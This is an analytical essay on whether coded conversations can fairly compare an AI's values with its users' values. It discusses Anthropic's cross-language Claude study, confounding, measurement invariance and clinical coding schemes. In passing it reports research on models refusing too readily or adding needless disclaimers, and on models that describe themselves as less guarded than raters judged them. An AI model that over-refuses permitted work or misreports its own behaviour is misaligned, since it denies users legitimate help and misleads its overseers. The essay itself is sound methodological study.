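Claude differed most across languages on warmth and rigor, and on candor and execution. It was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more polite, used more humor, and affirmed people's ideas more. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it was more likely to challenge assumptions and ask for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English, and it leaned toward depth in English and brevity in Arabic. It was most candid in Dutch and most focused on execution in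 Indonesian.

Anthropic concludes from this that a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who show Claude the same business plan may come away with different ideas of how good it is. This claim is about how Claude responds to the same request, so it depends on the controls working. The uncontrolled averages would be enough to measure how much warmth Hindi speakers encounter when they use Claude, whatever the cause.

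### What Anthropic controlled for

Anthropic controlled for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed. Controlling for a user value means, in effect, comparing conversations with the same user label. For example, the analysis compares Hindi and Russian conversations in which the coder recorded "encouragement" for the user, and separately compares those in which the coder did not.

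Users' values belong among the controls because Claude tends to mirror them, as Anthropic noted in its summary of the 2025 study. If people who write in different languages have different values, Claude's replies will differ even if Claude treats everyone alike.

Anthropic identified users' values by "the same process" as Claude's. This could mean that the coder applied one broad rule to both speakers and counted values that users only implied. It could also mean that the sampling, list of values and yes-or-no format were the same, but the instruction for users was narrower, like the one used in 2025. The phrase "user-expressed values" fits either reading, and how much of the effect of users' values the control can remove depends greatly on which is correct.

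If the coder also used the fixed list for users, the control may miss some of their values, because Anthropic built the list from AI values and nobody can control for a value that has no label. Suppose users in one language more often want to win an argument, which Claude rarely tries to do. If no label comes close to that wish, any effect it has on Claude's replies will look like an effect of the language.

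Even with identical instructions, the coder wouldn't read both speakers equally well, because users usually write much less than Claude. Small error rates also add up, because the coder makes 339 decisions about each speaker. A coder who wrongly marks an absent value as present 1% of the time would add three or four false values to the average list.

### What a partial control leaves behind

Residual confounding is the part of a misleading difference that remains after an imperfect control is applied.

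Suppose Claude behaves identically in two languages. It shows encouragement in 60% of conversations where the user values encouragement and in 20% of the others. In language A, 60% of users value encouragement, and in language B, 30% do. Only 30% of the users who value it say so, and the coder records the value only for those who do.

| | Language A | Language B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who value encouragement | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
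| Users who say so | 18% | 9% | 9 points |
| Claude shows it, all conversations | 44% | 32% | 12 points |
| Claude shows it, user says so | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Claude shows it, user doesn't say so | 40.5% | 29.2% | 11.3 points |

The raw gap of 12 points comes entirely from the users, so a perfect control would reduce it to zero. The control does work among users who say they value encouragement, but there are few of them. Everyone else goes into the group without the label, which is a mixture of people who don't value encouragement and people who do but never mention it. If h is the share of users who hold the value and s the share of holders who state it, the silent holders make up this much of the group:

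silent holders = h × (1 − s) / (1 − s × h)

This comes to 51% in language A and 23% in language B. Claude encourages users who value encouragement without saying so as often as it encourages those who say so, so the two languages still look different. Averaging the gaps in the last two rows, weighted by the number of conversations, leaves a difference of 9.7 points. The control should have removed the whole difference, but it removed less than a fifth of it.

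A better coder or more talkative users would help, though less than one might expect. If half of the holders stated the value, 7.8 of the 12 points would remain, and 2.1 points would remain even if 90% did. False positives make the control worse. If the coder also recorded the value for 5% of the users who lacked it, the original 9.7 points would rise to 10.7.

The example is too pessimistic in some ways. Two groups of users will seldom differ as much as 60% and 30%. With 50% and 40%, the raw gap is only 4 points, and about 3 remain after the control. The real analysis also had other controls, such as topic, which can remove part of what the control for user values missed. Someone asking for help after a breakup, for example, probably wants some warmth, and the topic is evidence of this even if they don't say so. Controlling for topic can't help when people with the same task and topic want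 different things, as two people asking for feedback on a business plan well might.

Even a small leftover can matter, because the differences in the study are small too. For a single yes-or-no value that Claude shows in 38% of conversations, 9.7 points is about 0.2σ, similar to the larger leans in the table of models. An axis combines many values, so its leftover could be smaller, or larger if several unstated wishes push the same way. A large sample doesn't remove this bias. With about 15,500 conversations per language, random variation would typically move a language's average by only about 0.008σ, so even a tiny bias could be several times that size and look like a solid finding.

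The controls for task and topic make it less likely that the language differences come from people in different languages asking for different things. But the controls are incomplete. In the example, users in both languages could ask for exactly the same thing and differ only in what they hope to get and don't mention. Readers can easily miss this. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), a newsletter about multilingual products, concludes that the language differences "cannot be explained away" by people asking for different things.

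### How readily people state their values

The example assumed that users in both languages were equally likely to say what they valued. If they aren't, controlling for user values can create a difference where there was none.

Suppose half of the users in each language value encouragement and Claude again behaves identically, so there is no raw gap. Of the users who value encouragement, 60% say so in language A but only 10% do in language B. The group without the label therefore contains many more people in B than in A who value encouragement but don't say so, and Claude encourages them. After the control, Claude seems to show encouragement about 6 points more often in B, but only because users there state the value less often.

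If Hindi speakers were less likely than Russian speakers to say they wanted encouragement, this alone would make Claude look warmer in Hindi. If they were more likely to say so, the study would understate the real difference.

Even a simple comparison between groups of users, with one coding rule throughout, requires the coder to catch the same share of values in each group. A narrow rule may not do this, because it catches only the values people choose to state, and how often they state them can depend on the situation. In Huang and colleagues' data, Claude stated a value in 35.9% of the conversations where it responded neutrally to the user's values and in 91.4% of those where it strongly resisted them, under the same coding rule.

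People, too, probably have more reason to name their principles in a dispute than when asking for a recipe. If honesty mattered to 80% of users in calm conversations and 40% in heated ones, and they stated it at Claude's two rates, the coder would record it for 29% of the calm users and 37% of the heated ones. The order would be reversed. (Claude's rates are for stating any value at all, so this is only an illustration.)

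*Beyond Surface Cues* (Shrestha, 2026) offers some indirect evidence that a coder limited to explicit cues can miss different amounts of information in different languages, even when the task is the same. Shrestha analysed 89,253 texts that 12 language models wrote in English, French and Chinese about people in 18 occupations. Removing direct cues to a person's identity made identity labels much harder to predict from the English and Chinese texts, but had a much smaller effect in French, apparently because the French texts conveyed more of this information indirectly.

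Models wrote these texts, and a person's identity isn't a value, so the result can't show whether Hindi speakers are more reticent with Claude than Russian speakers. But it does give reason to doubt that users are equally explicit across 20 languages.

### When the control removes too much

Counting users' implied values would catch many users who hold a value without stating it. But it would also let coders infer users' values from Claude's replies. For example, a coder might take Claude's reassurance as a sign that the user wanted reassurance. Controlling for that label would then remove some of Claude's own behaviour from the comparison.

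Suppose users in two languages are alike, but Claude shows warmth in 50% of conversations in one language and 30% in the other. Suppose also that the coder records "warmth" for the user in 80% of the conversations where Claude is warm and in 10% of the rest. Controlling for this label reduces the gap from 20 points to about 10, so half of a real difference disappears. These numbers are again hypothetical, and the 80% is deliberately high.

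Claude's replies can also change which values users express, even when the coder makes no mistake. Someone who receives a harsh critique may write back asking for kindness, which they would never have mentioned if Claude had been gentler. The coder correctly records "kindness" for that user, but the control treats the request as part of the user's starting position.

A narrow rule for coding user values tends to leave in differences that come from users, while a broad rule risks removing differences that come from Claude. These errors can have opposite effects, so the published differences could be too large for one pair of languages and too small for another.

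### The study's own checks

According to The Decoder, Anthropic manually reviewed the labels and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but it doesn't rule out some remaining language-related bias.

Manual review can show whether the labels fit the text, but not whether a user who never mentioned encouragement was hoping for some.

The translation test checks for a different problem, that the coder might judge the same content differently depending on the language. Hindi, for example, marks politeness in its pronouns and verbs, and a coder might mistake this ordinary grammar for warmth. If a conversation gets the same labels in English and in Hindi translation, this kind of error is less likely.

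The smallest bias the test could detect depends partly on the number of conversations per language. If the coder's scores for a conversation and its translation correlate at 0.8, and each of the eight languages has all 800 conversations, the test could measure a shift in the coder's average to within about 0.04σ. That is precise enough to detect a bias as large as most of the differences between models. With 100 conversations per language, the margin would be about 0.12σ, and the test could miss such a bias.

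Translations also differ from what people write in their own language. In Shrestha's data, translation made a text's original language substantially harder to identify, and masking names made it harder still. Translation evidently removes some of the features that make a text typical of its language. Those may be the features that influence the coder, so a coder could pass the test and still misjudge text originally written in Hindi.

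Most importantly, translation doesn't change how openly a user states their values. If an English speaker never mentioned wanting encouragement, the Hindi translation won't mention it either. Even if the coder's results for the two versions matched perfectly, that would show only that it treats the languages alike, not whether people who write in them are equally open about what they want.

Anthropic also defends its method by arguing that the results match people's impressions of the models. Users had commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and Anthropic had itself described Sonnet 4.6 as warm when it launched. This match is some evidence for the comparison between models, though The Decoder objects that agreement with Anthropic's own descriptions isn't an independent check. It doesn't support the comparison between languages, because few people can compare Claude's manner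 in Hindi with its manner in Russian.

Other evidence also suggests that language makes some difference. Anthropic's evaluations of its models had already found that what Claude knows and how it handles sensitive requests differ between languages. Tests like these normally use set prompts, so their results don't depend on the unspoken wishes of real users. But they don't measure warmth or rigor, so they make the July findings more plausible without confirming how large the differences are.

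Researchers don't need to measure users' values if they fix the user in advance. *Model vs. User* (2026), a study of how an assistant's values shift during a conversation, had one language model play the user throughout, so the researchers could attribute differences between conditions to the assistant without statistical adjustment. The experiment covered two conflicts between values, with five scenarios each, in English conversations of up to ten turns. However, the absolute scores depend on that simulated user, and real people may be less consistent, more varied or more persuasive.

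## What it takes for a score to mean the same for both speakers

Psychologists have long had to ask whether a questionnaire works the same way in different groups. Hirschfeld and von Brachel point out that average scores may differ because the groups differ in the trait or because the score relates to the trait differently in each group. Measurement invariance rules out the second explanation, and the theory behind it also applies to a coder scoring two speakers.

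### The factor model

Most of the theory rests on a simple model of how a trait produces an answer:

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The loading is how many points the score rises when the trait rises by one. The intercept is the score when the trait is zero, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer. All three can differ between groups.

Suppose a company measures assertiveness by asking staff to rate, from 1 to 5, how often they speak up in meetings. Managers chair the meetings, so their scores follow 1.5 + 0.7 × assertiveness, while interns' scores follow 0.5 + 0.7 × assertiveness. A manager and an intern whose assertiveness is 3 will score 3.6 and 2.6. The intern looks less assertive only because the intercepts differ. If interns speak only when someone calls on them, their loading might be 0.2 instead of 0.7. Raising assertiveness from 1 to 5 would then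 add 0.8 points to an intern's score, compared with 2.8 for a manager's. The question would be a poor measure of assertiveness for interns, and adding a constant to their scores wouldn't fix it.

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, used a general definition that doesn't depend on this particular model:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x is the score, w is the trait, v is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that once we know someone's trait level, their group gives us no further information about their score.

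Meredith's example was a set of 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men in their early fifties. A model that gave each test the same intercept and error variance for both sexes fitted poorly (p = 0.002). One of the tests that contributed to the poor fit measured general knowledge. Meredith was almost certain that the men had an advantage on it because they had more education, which the ability factors were not meant to capture.

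### Four levels of invariance

Researchers usually test invariance in steps, and each step permits a further kind of comparison.

| Level | What must be equal across groups | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which traits | Structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Associations between the trait and other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the trait |
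| Strict | Also the error variances | Raw scores, including who passes a cut-off |

Different claims about AI and human values require different levels of measurement invariance. To say that warmth and rigor oppose each other in users as they do in Claude, a researcher needs configural invariance. Metric invariance is enough to compare how strongly a value is associated with something else, such as the topic of conversation. The claim that Claude expresses a value more than its users do compares averages, so it requires at least scalar invariance.

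Strict invariance matters most when people use scores to make decisions. Suppose two job applicants from different groups both have a true ability one point below the pass mark. If the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 2 in the second, the first applicant has about a 16% chance of passing and the second about 31%. Meredith argued for this reason that fairness in hiring and admissions requires strict invariance. Wu, Li and Zumbo go further and treat it as necessary for any claim that a construct is comparable across groups.

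Researchers first fit a model that requires only the same structure in both groups. They then set one more group of parameters equal across the two groups at each step and check whether the fit gets noticeably worse. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit. Gareau, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing, Interpreting, and Testing the Invariance of the Actor-Partner Interdependence Model*, treat a drop of more than 0.002 as a warning.

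Gareau and colleagues used data from 123 couples who answered questions about their relationship. Requiring equal loadings for men and women lowered the CFI by 0.005, mainly because of one of the four satisfaction questions, which had a loading of 0.49 for men and 0.75 for women. They let that loading differ and kept the others equal, an approach called partial invariance. The remaining questions give both groups a common scale, so the researcher can still compare them, but the method is credible only if most of the questions have equal loadings and there is some reason why the exception differs.

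### Yes-or-no codes

A coder either records "honesty" or doesn't, rather than rating it from 1 to 5. Meredith extended the theory to such yes-or-no cases by assuming that each answer depends on a hidden continuous score and is "yes" whenever that score passes a threshold. For a coder, the hidden score would be something like the amount of evidence for honesty in the speaker's messages. Invariance then means that if two speakers hold a value equally strongly, the coder should be equally likely to record it for both.

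As a made-up example, suppose the evidence for a value in a conversation equals the value's strength plus random error with a standard deviation of 1. The coder records the value for the AI when the evidence exceeds 1, but for users, who have to state the value, only when it exceeds 2.5.

| Strength of the value | Chance of a code for the AI | Chance of a code for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 1% |
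| 1 | 50% | 7% |
| 2 | 84% | 31% |
| 3 | 98% | 69% |

At every level, the coder is more likely to record the value for the AI. The gap varies from 15 points in the top row to 53 in the third, so no single correction works for all users. If a value is either present or absent, the condition reduces to equal sensitivity and equal specificity for both speakers. If either differs, so does the formula linking true rates to recorded ones.

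Researchers normally need data to find out whether a questionnaire is invariant, but with mixed rules they can tell from the coding instructions. According to Meredith, one way invariance fails is when the score depends directly on the group, and mixed rules make the code depend directly on who is speaking. This is true whether the trait is defined as what guides a speaker or what a speaker states.

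A statistical test might not catch this. In the example, the narrow rule raises the threshold for users by 1.5. If it did so for every value, and all the loadings were equal, the data would look the same as if both speakers had the same thresholds and users cared 1.5 points less about everything. The model would fit well, and the researcher would report this as a real difference in values. In practice, the thresholds wouldn't all rise by the same amount, because people often say they want clarity and hardly ever say they want courtesy. A test could detect that unevenness, but not the part of the shift that all the values share. Meredith likewise warned that a good fit doesn't necessarily prove invariance. Partial invariance wouldn't solve the problem either, because it requires the coder to treat some values alike for both speakers, and mixed rules apply to every value.

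### The same words in different roles

Matched rules remove this built-in failure, but they don't guarantee invariance. Suppose a coder applies one broad rule to both speakers, who care equally about accuracy. The user asks when taxes are due. The AI gives the exact date, adds what happens if it falls on a weekend and says which part it isn't sure of. The AI has had three chances to show accuracy and the user none, because it's hard to show accuracy in a short question. In the factor model, the loading is high for the AI and close to zero for the user.

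Other values favour the user. Someone who asks six follow-up questions about volcanoes shows curiosity, but an assistant that answers them may have little occasion to. And some values can hardly vary in one of the roles. An AI that patiently rewrites a paragraph for the fifth time is doing what it does for everyone, whereas a user who patiently asks for a fifth version is probably a patient person. (Some systems for coding therapy sessions avoid the problem by giving therapist and client separate codes.)

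Meredith thought this sort of bias probably comes from traits the test was never meant to measure, such as education in the general-knowledge test. In a conversation, these could include how much someone writes, how fluent they are and whether they are the one asking. Meredith also noted that a test can be invariant between men and women but not once the researcher divides each sex by age. Similarly, a coding rule that treats users and Claude alike in English might not do so in Hindi.

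The same questionnaire item can work differently for people and language models. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires written for people to nine models in Chinese and English. They got no valid answer to 13.3% of the items, even after retries. The share was 35.6% for one questionnaire's extraversion items, but below 3.4% for dominance, moral disengagement and sadistic impulse. The unanswered items mostly asked respondents to describe their social or emotional life, which people can normally do without trouble.

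### Two speakers in one conversation

Standard tests of invariance also assume that the groups are independent, like separate random samples of men and women. A user and an AI in the same conversation respond to each other, so they are not independent. Researchers who study couples have the same problem. Sakaluk and Camanto (2026), who describe software for analysing such pairs in *dySEM*, warn that treating partners as independent produces too many false positives.

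In the alternative that Gareau and colleagues explain, each row of the data is a couple instead of a person, and one model contains both partners' answers to every question. The errors on matching questions are allowed to correlate, so that if both partners give an unusual answer to the third question, this isn't treated as a shared trait. The researcher then adds equality constraints between the partners in the usual order. This model is larger, so it needs more couples.

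*Dyadic measurement invariance and its importance for replicability in romantic relationship science* (Sakaluk, Fisher and Kilshaw, 2021) reports such tests on 282 heterosexual couples, using measures of relationship well-being, personality and sexuality. Several popular measures did well, but a few showed worrying differences between partners, and others either weren't invariant or fitted both men and women badly. These partners were in the same kind of relationship and answered the same questions, while a user and an assistant have much less in common.

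For coded dialogue, each row would be a conversation, with separate columns for each speaker's scores on several related values, such as honesty and candor. Letting the errors for matching labels correlate would help, because a coder who likes the word "honesty" may apply it to both speakers. But the correlation would also absorb real mirroring of that one value, and the model couldn't separate this from the coder's preference for the label.

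Conversations also differ from couples in how many distinct speakers are on each side, and no adjustment for pairs can fix this. A study of 123 couples has 123 men and 123 women, but a study of 300,000 conversations has a great many users and only a handful of models. The users' scores vary largely because people differ, whereas the AI's scores vary because the same model behaves differently in different conversations. People who value honesty might also tend to value humility, while a single AI shows honesty when someone wants feedback on a novel and humility when someone asks about a rash. Honesty and humility would then be correlated in the users' scores but not in the AI's, so even configural invariance could fail, even if the coding were perfect. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), a paper against using human tests on AI, lists whether a model counts as an individual or a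 population among the field's open problems.

### Tests on people and language models

To show what a failure looks like, Sühr and colleagues treated GPT-4 as a population. They gave it a personality questionnaire 100 times, with some randomness in its answers. They then compared the loadings for the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure open-mindedness, with published loadings from 470 people.

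For people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in answers. For GPT-4 it was 0.25, or about 6%, and the item's loadings on the other four traits were all below 0.3. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the item can't measure GPT-4's personality, whether because it works differently for the model or because the model has no such trait.

This is thin evidence about language models in general because it comes from one item and one old model. The analysis also left out 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to them every time. Sühr and colleagues estimated the loadings with principal component analysis, which gives no fit index for the statistical model as a whole. They report that their earlier experiments, which varied GPT-4's answers by assigning it personas, also found no invariance.

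A larger test gave the models a better chance. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) had four models answer personality questionnaires as particular people would. They gave each model information about a person, ranging from basic demographics to a long record of survey answers, and compared its answers with that person's own. Their network method groups items that go together and measures each item's loading by how strongly it is connected to the rest of its group.

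| | 44-item questionnaire | 60-item questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Twin-2K-500, a survey of about 2,000 Americans | 702 Americans surveyed during the pandemic |
| Configural | full in about half of comparisons, mostly partial in the rest | partial in all but one |
| Metric | none | partial in all |
| Items with different loadings | more than half | fewer than half |

The second questionnaire's results look better, but people's answers to it didn't form five clean groups, and Zhang and Ma had to remove misplaced items before comparing loadings. Partial invariance among the remaining items is a modest result, especially for models whose only task was to imitate those people.

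Zhang and Ma didn't test the scalar and strict levels. The models' answers varied less than people's, and Zhang and Ma argue that this compression would make such tests fail for reasons largely unrelated to what the items mean. That is a fair reason to look at structure separately, but it leaves open whether average scores are comparable. Compression is also itself a difference in how traits turn into scores.

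Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave six models 21 questionnaires in *AIPsychoBench*. With the original wording, only 70.1% of the answers were valid, because models often replied that an AI doesn't go to parties or that both options had merits. Asking the models to play someone taking a psychological test raised this to 90.4%, but shifted scores by 2–3% on average. In 43 of 112 subcategories, scores in another language differed from the English ones by 5% to 20.2%. The study shows that models' scores depend on framing and language, but it doesn't test whether a score means the same for a model and a person, because it compares models only with one another.

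Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things assistants do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, instead of using human questionnaires. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors that were almost the same in both halves of the data. But the overall fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.646; researchers usually want at least 0.90. Another fit index, the RMSEA, was more acceptable at 0.072. No people took the questionnaire, so the study can't show whether its scores mean the same for people as for models.

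All of this evidence concerns questionnaires, not coded dialogue. A model that gives an odd answer to a question about parties is playing the role of test-taker badly or not at all. In coded dialogue, neither speaker fills in a questionnaire, and the coder interprets both. That could make invariance easier to achieve, and observers do pick up real differences between models. In Contreras's study, human raters and language-model judges agreed moderately well about the models' behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.51. However, the difference in roles remains, and none of these studies measured its effect.

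### Whether stated and enacted values are the same trait

Research on human motives gives some reason to doubt that stated and enacted values are signs of a single underlying value. The discussion so far has assumed that they are, and that statements are the harder sign to find.

David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued in 1989 that people have two kinds of motive. Self-attributed motives are the ones people report when asked. Implicit motives operate outside awareness, and psychologists measure them by having people write stories about pictures and coding the stories for themes such as achievement or power. In *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?*, a book-chapter version of the argument, they note that the two measures had given conflicting results since the earliest work on achievement, even when they had the same name. Thrash and Elliot (2002) explain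 that McClelland and his colleagues considered the two kinds of motive independent constructs, although both drive behaviour.

Later data support at least the weak correlation. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined 56 samples totaling 6,151 people and found an overall correlation of 0.13. It was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation and 0.04 for power, where the confidence interval included zero. At 0.13, either measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

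If values work like this, the objection to mixed rules becomes stronger. An explicit-only list of users' values would be a list of something else, not an incomplete list of the values that guide them. Dividing a count by the coder's sensitivity to estimate how many users really held a value would make no sense. "Honesty" could refer to one trait on the AI's side and a different trait on the user's side, so a match wouldn't show that the speakers had anything in common.

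The parallel is imperfect. Writing a story and filling in a questionnaire are very different tasks, and some of the disagreement between them may come from the format. A coder, by contrast, reads stated and enacted values from the same transcript. The broad rule for the AI also counts stated values, so the AI's list mixes stated and enacted values. *Knowing But Not Doing* reports moderate correlations between statements and behaviour for both people and models, which suggests that the link isn't always so weak.

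Contreras, though, found a much weaker link for models. Human raters judged 300 samples of the models' writing on the same five factors that the questionnaire measured, and the average correlation with the models' descriptions of themselves was 0.09. On guardedness, where raters and judges agreed best about the models' behaviour, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but raters found it slightly more so. Only verbosity showed a sizeable correlation, at 0.40, and with 25 models even that is uncertain. (The gap could be smaller for values that a model mentions unprompted in a conversation.)

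The evidence doesn't show whether stated and enacted values are distinct traits or loosely related signs of one trait. Either way, researchers should compare stated values with stated values and enacted values with enacted values, and check each comparison separately for invariance.

### When prediction is enough

A practical researcher might reply that none of this matters if the labels are useful. Suppose a travel site finds that 70% of users who mention thrift book the cheaper hotel, compared with 40% of everyone else. The site can use the label to decide which hotels to show first, even if the coder misses half of the thrifty users and thrift in a chat differs from thrift in a personality test.

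Zhang and Ma's models failed every test of metric invariance on the first questionnaire, but their answers were still informative. When Zhang and Ma corrected the models' answers using real answers from a quarter or half of the participants, the corrected scores came closer to reproducing how personality related to other traits among the remaining people. Sühr and colleagues object to human tests but accept that benchmarks can rank AI models reliably without measuring any trait. For instance, when researchers recreated two well-known image-recognition tests with new pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same.

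However, how good a prediction is depends on what it is for. In Zhang and Ma's tests on classic decision problems, the models' answers were 68–72% accurate on average, but the correlation between a model's answers and people's was mostly below 0.30 on individual tasks. That may be good enough to estimate how a crowd will answer, but not to tell which members will answer differently.

Showing that a score predicts behavior also does little to justify comparing the two speakers. According to Sühr and colleagues, rankings of models hold up across tests only if the models were trained on the same data, so a comparison between models and people on one task may well not hold on another. Even if separate checks showed that "thrift" predicts what the travel site's users book and which hotels its AI recommends, the site couldn't conclude from the two counts that its AI was thriftier than its customers.

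## How research on human conversation codes two speakers

Researchers were coding recorded conversations between unequal speakers, such as doctors and patients or counsellors and clients, long before chatbots existed. They often code each speaker by different rules because the two have different roles. This is usually sound, partly because the researchers are careful about which scores they compare.

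### Shared codes with a few exceptions

The Roter Interaction Analysis System, which Debra Roter and colleagues developed in the 1980s for medical visits, comes closest to coding both speakers by the same rules. The coder listens to a recording, divides each speaker's talk into utterances (the smallest stretches of speech that can carry a code) and gives each utterance one code. *A method for communication analysis in prosthodontics* (Sondell, Söderfeldt and Palmqvist, 1998) reproduces the 40 codes in the 1993 manual. Thirty-three apply to both doctor and patient, including those for laughing, showing disapproval and asking about lifestyle. Six apply only to doctors, including two for counselling patients on what to do. One, for giving psychosocial information, applies only to patients.

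Sondell and colleagues adapted the system for Swedish dentistry and coded ten visits containing 4,181 utterances. Dentists produced 59% of the talk. About 65% of their utterances were task-focused, such as giving instructions, compared with 53% of patients' utterances, and the rest were socioemotional. (These figures imply that about 60% of all talk was task-focused, though the study gives 63%.)

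This compares two speakers directly, and the coding supports the comparison fairly well. The few codes reserved for one speaker hardly affect the broad split. For instance, only a doctor's "mm-hm" has its own code, but a coder would presumably count a patient's as showing agreement, and both codes are socioemotional. Comparing how often each speaker shows agreement would be riskier, because only the patient's count would include "mm-hms".

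Earlier studies reported correlations of 0.76 to 0.96 between coders for all but the rare codes. In the dental study, one person did the coding, then recoded four pages three months later and gave about two-thirds of the utterances the same code. None of these figures is reported separately for each speaker, so they don't show whether coders coded both speakers equally well.

Another common comparison, verbal dominance, avoids most of the difficulty. *Parent Race and Communication During Elective Pediatric Surgery Consultations* defines it as the number of statements the clinician makes divided by the number the parent makes. Coders have to agree on where each statement begins and ends, but not on what it means. For the Swedish dentists and their patients, the ratio would be about 1.4.

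Researchers also use the codes to score how patient-centred a visit is. In *Exploring patient-centered aspects of home care communication*, a medical question raises this score if the patient asks it and lowers it if the care provider does. This difference is deliberate, since a visit is more centred on patients when they ask the questions. It isn't a problem here because the score describes the whole visit and doesn't compare the speakers.

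### Separate codes for counsellor and client

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that helps people talk themselves into a change, such as drinking less. *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)* (Miller, Moyers and colleagues, 2008) divides both speakers' talk into utterances, each a complete thought, but gives the speakers entirely different codes. The counsellor's utterances are sorted into 15 main categories, such as affirming, confronting and reflecting back what the client said. The client's codes record whether an utterance leans towards the change ("change talk") or away from it ("sustain talk"), and whether it gives a reason, makes a commitment or reports a step already taken.

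Some of the client rules are very literal. In one of the manual's examples, a counsellor says that quitting has its advantages and the client replies that it would be nice. Miller and colleagues think this probably indicates desire, but the coder can't record it as "desire" because the client didn't use a word like "want" or "wish". The reply can still count as change talk under a catch-all code.

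The counsellor, by contrast, gets credit for putting the client's unstated thoughts into words. When a client complains that everyone is nagging them about their drinking, the counsellor might compare those people to crows pecking at the client. The coder records a "complex reflection" for the counsellor, but no code for the client feeling pecked at. As with mixed rules, something the client may well have felt appears only on the counsellor's record.

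But the manual never compares the two records. Each of its summary scores uses one speaker's codes, such as the counsellor's ratio of reflections to questions or the client's share of change talk. In the original version, coders did time how long each person spoke. They agreed almost perfectly on the times, but Miller and colleagues dropped the measure because it took extra work and didn't improve predictions.

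*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) applied the system to conversations between 106 smokers and a GPT-4o counsellor. Separate instances of GPT-4o coded the transcripts, using five categories for the counsellor and three for the client. On ten transcripts, the coder's agreement with four human annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.68 for the counsellor's codes and 0.67 for the clients', where 1 is perfect. The study then ran the same coder on transcripts of human counselling.

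| | Low-quality human sessions | High-quality human sessions | Chatbot sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellor's responses that fit the method | 48% | 92% | 98% |
| Client's change talk | 23% | 53% | 59% |

Each row compares speakers in the same role under the same rule, so subtracting 59 from 98 doesn't show that the AI outscored its clients by 39 points, even though coders were about equally reliable on both sides. The comparison within each row is also somewhat imprecise, because most of the human transcripts were demonstrations from the internet and many weren't about smoking.

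### Hints and explicit concerns

The Verona Coding Definitions of Emotional Sequences distinguish what patients state from what they imply. *Coding patient emotional cues and concerns in medical consultations* (Zimmermann, Del Piccolo and colleagues, 2011) defines a concern as a clear, explicit expression of an unpleasant emotion, and a cue as a verbal or non-verbal hint of one. A patient who says "I'm terrified of the operation" expresses a concern, while one who mentions having hardly slept since the scan gives a cue. Coders label the two separately, so readers can see how much of the count depends on inference.

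Each coded unit is a single cue or concern and the clinician's immediate response. The coder also notes whether the clinician elicited the cue or concern or the patient raised it unprompted. According to *Affective communication with patients with limited health literacy*, a cue counts as elicited by the clinician if it connects logically with the clinician's previous turn.

For the clinician's response, Del Piccolo, de Haes and colleagues (2011), in *Development of the Verona coding definitions of emotional sequences*, ask two yes-or-no questions, whether it is explicit and whether it gives the patient room to say more. They then divide the answers into 17 narrower categories. These are some possible responses to the patient who hasn't slept:

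| | Gives room | Closes the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "What's been keeping you awake?" | "Poor sleep is common after a scan." |
| Not explicit | silence, or "mm-hm" | "Let's check your blood pressure." |

"Explicit" means different things for the two speakers. A patient is explicit when they name an emotion, and a clinician is explicit when their response refers to what the patient expressed. If patients were explicit 30% of the time and clinicians 60%, that wouldn't mean the clinicians were more open about their feelings.

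In reliability studies that each used 20 psychiatric consultations, coders' agreement beyond chance was 0.70 for patients' cues and concerns and 0.90 for clinicians' responses. The gap is probably because coders have to find the cues and concerns in everything the patient says, but they know where to look for the clinician's response.

*Coding the negative emotions of family members and patients*, which covers conversations before high-risk surgery, reports a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.99 for the Chinese version. Both figures are high, but they presumably measure how well coders find emotions that patients express, so a frightened patient who shows no sign of fear wouldn't count as a miss. Even a 1% false positive rate can matter when cues are rare. If the figures applied to single utterances and 1% of utterances contained a cue, about half of the recorded cues would be false.

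### How often one code follows another

Researchers can relate two speakers with different codes through sequential analysis, in which they measure how often a particular code for one speaker follows a particular code for the other. Martin, Moyers and colleagues adapted the motivational interviewing codes for this purpose in *Motivational Interviewing Sequential Code for Observing Process Exchanges (MI-SCOPE) Coder's Manual*.

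*Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* applied the approach to 66 sessions with people with schizophrenia. Therapists and patients each made more than 6,000 statements. For each type of therapist statement, the researchers calculated how often the patient responded with sustain talk, change talk or something neutral.

| Therapist's statement | Then sustain talk | Then change talk | Then neutral |
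|---|---|---|---|
| Question about not taking medication | 58% | 8% | 35% |
| Two-sided question | 19% | 36% | 45% |
| Other | 6% | 7% | 87% |

Sustain talk was nearly ten times as common after a question about not taking medication as after an "other" statement. This compares patients' statements only with other statements by patients, so the two speakers don't need a common scale. If a stricter coder missed a random half of all sustain talk, the rates would fall to 29% and 3%, but their ratio would stay the same. (The odds ratio would fall from about 22 to 13.)

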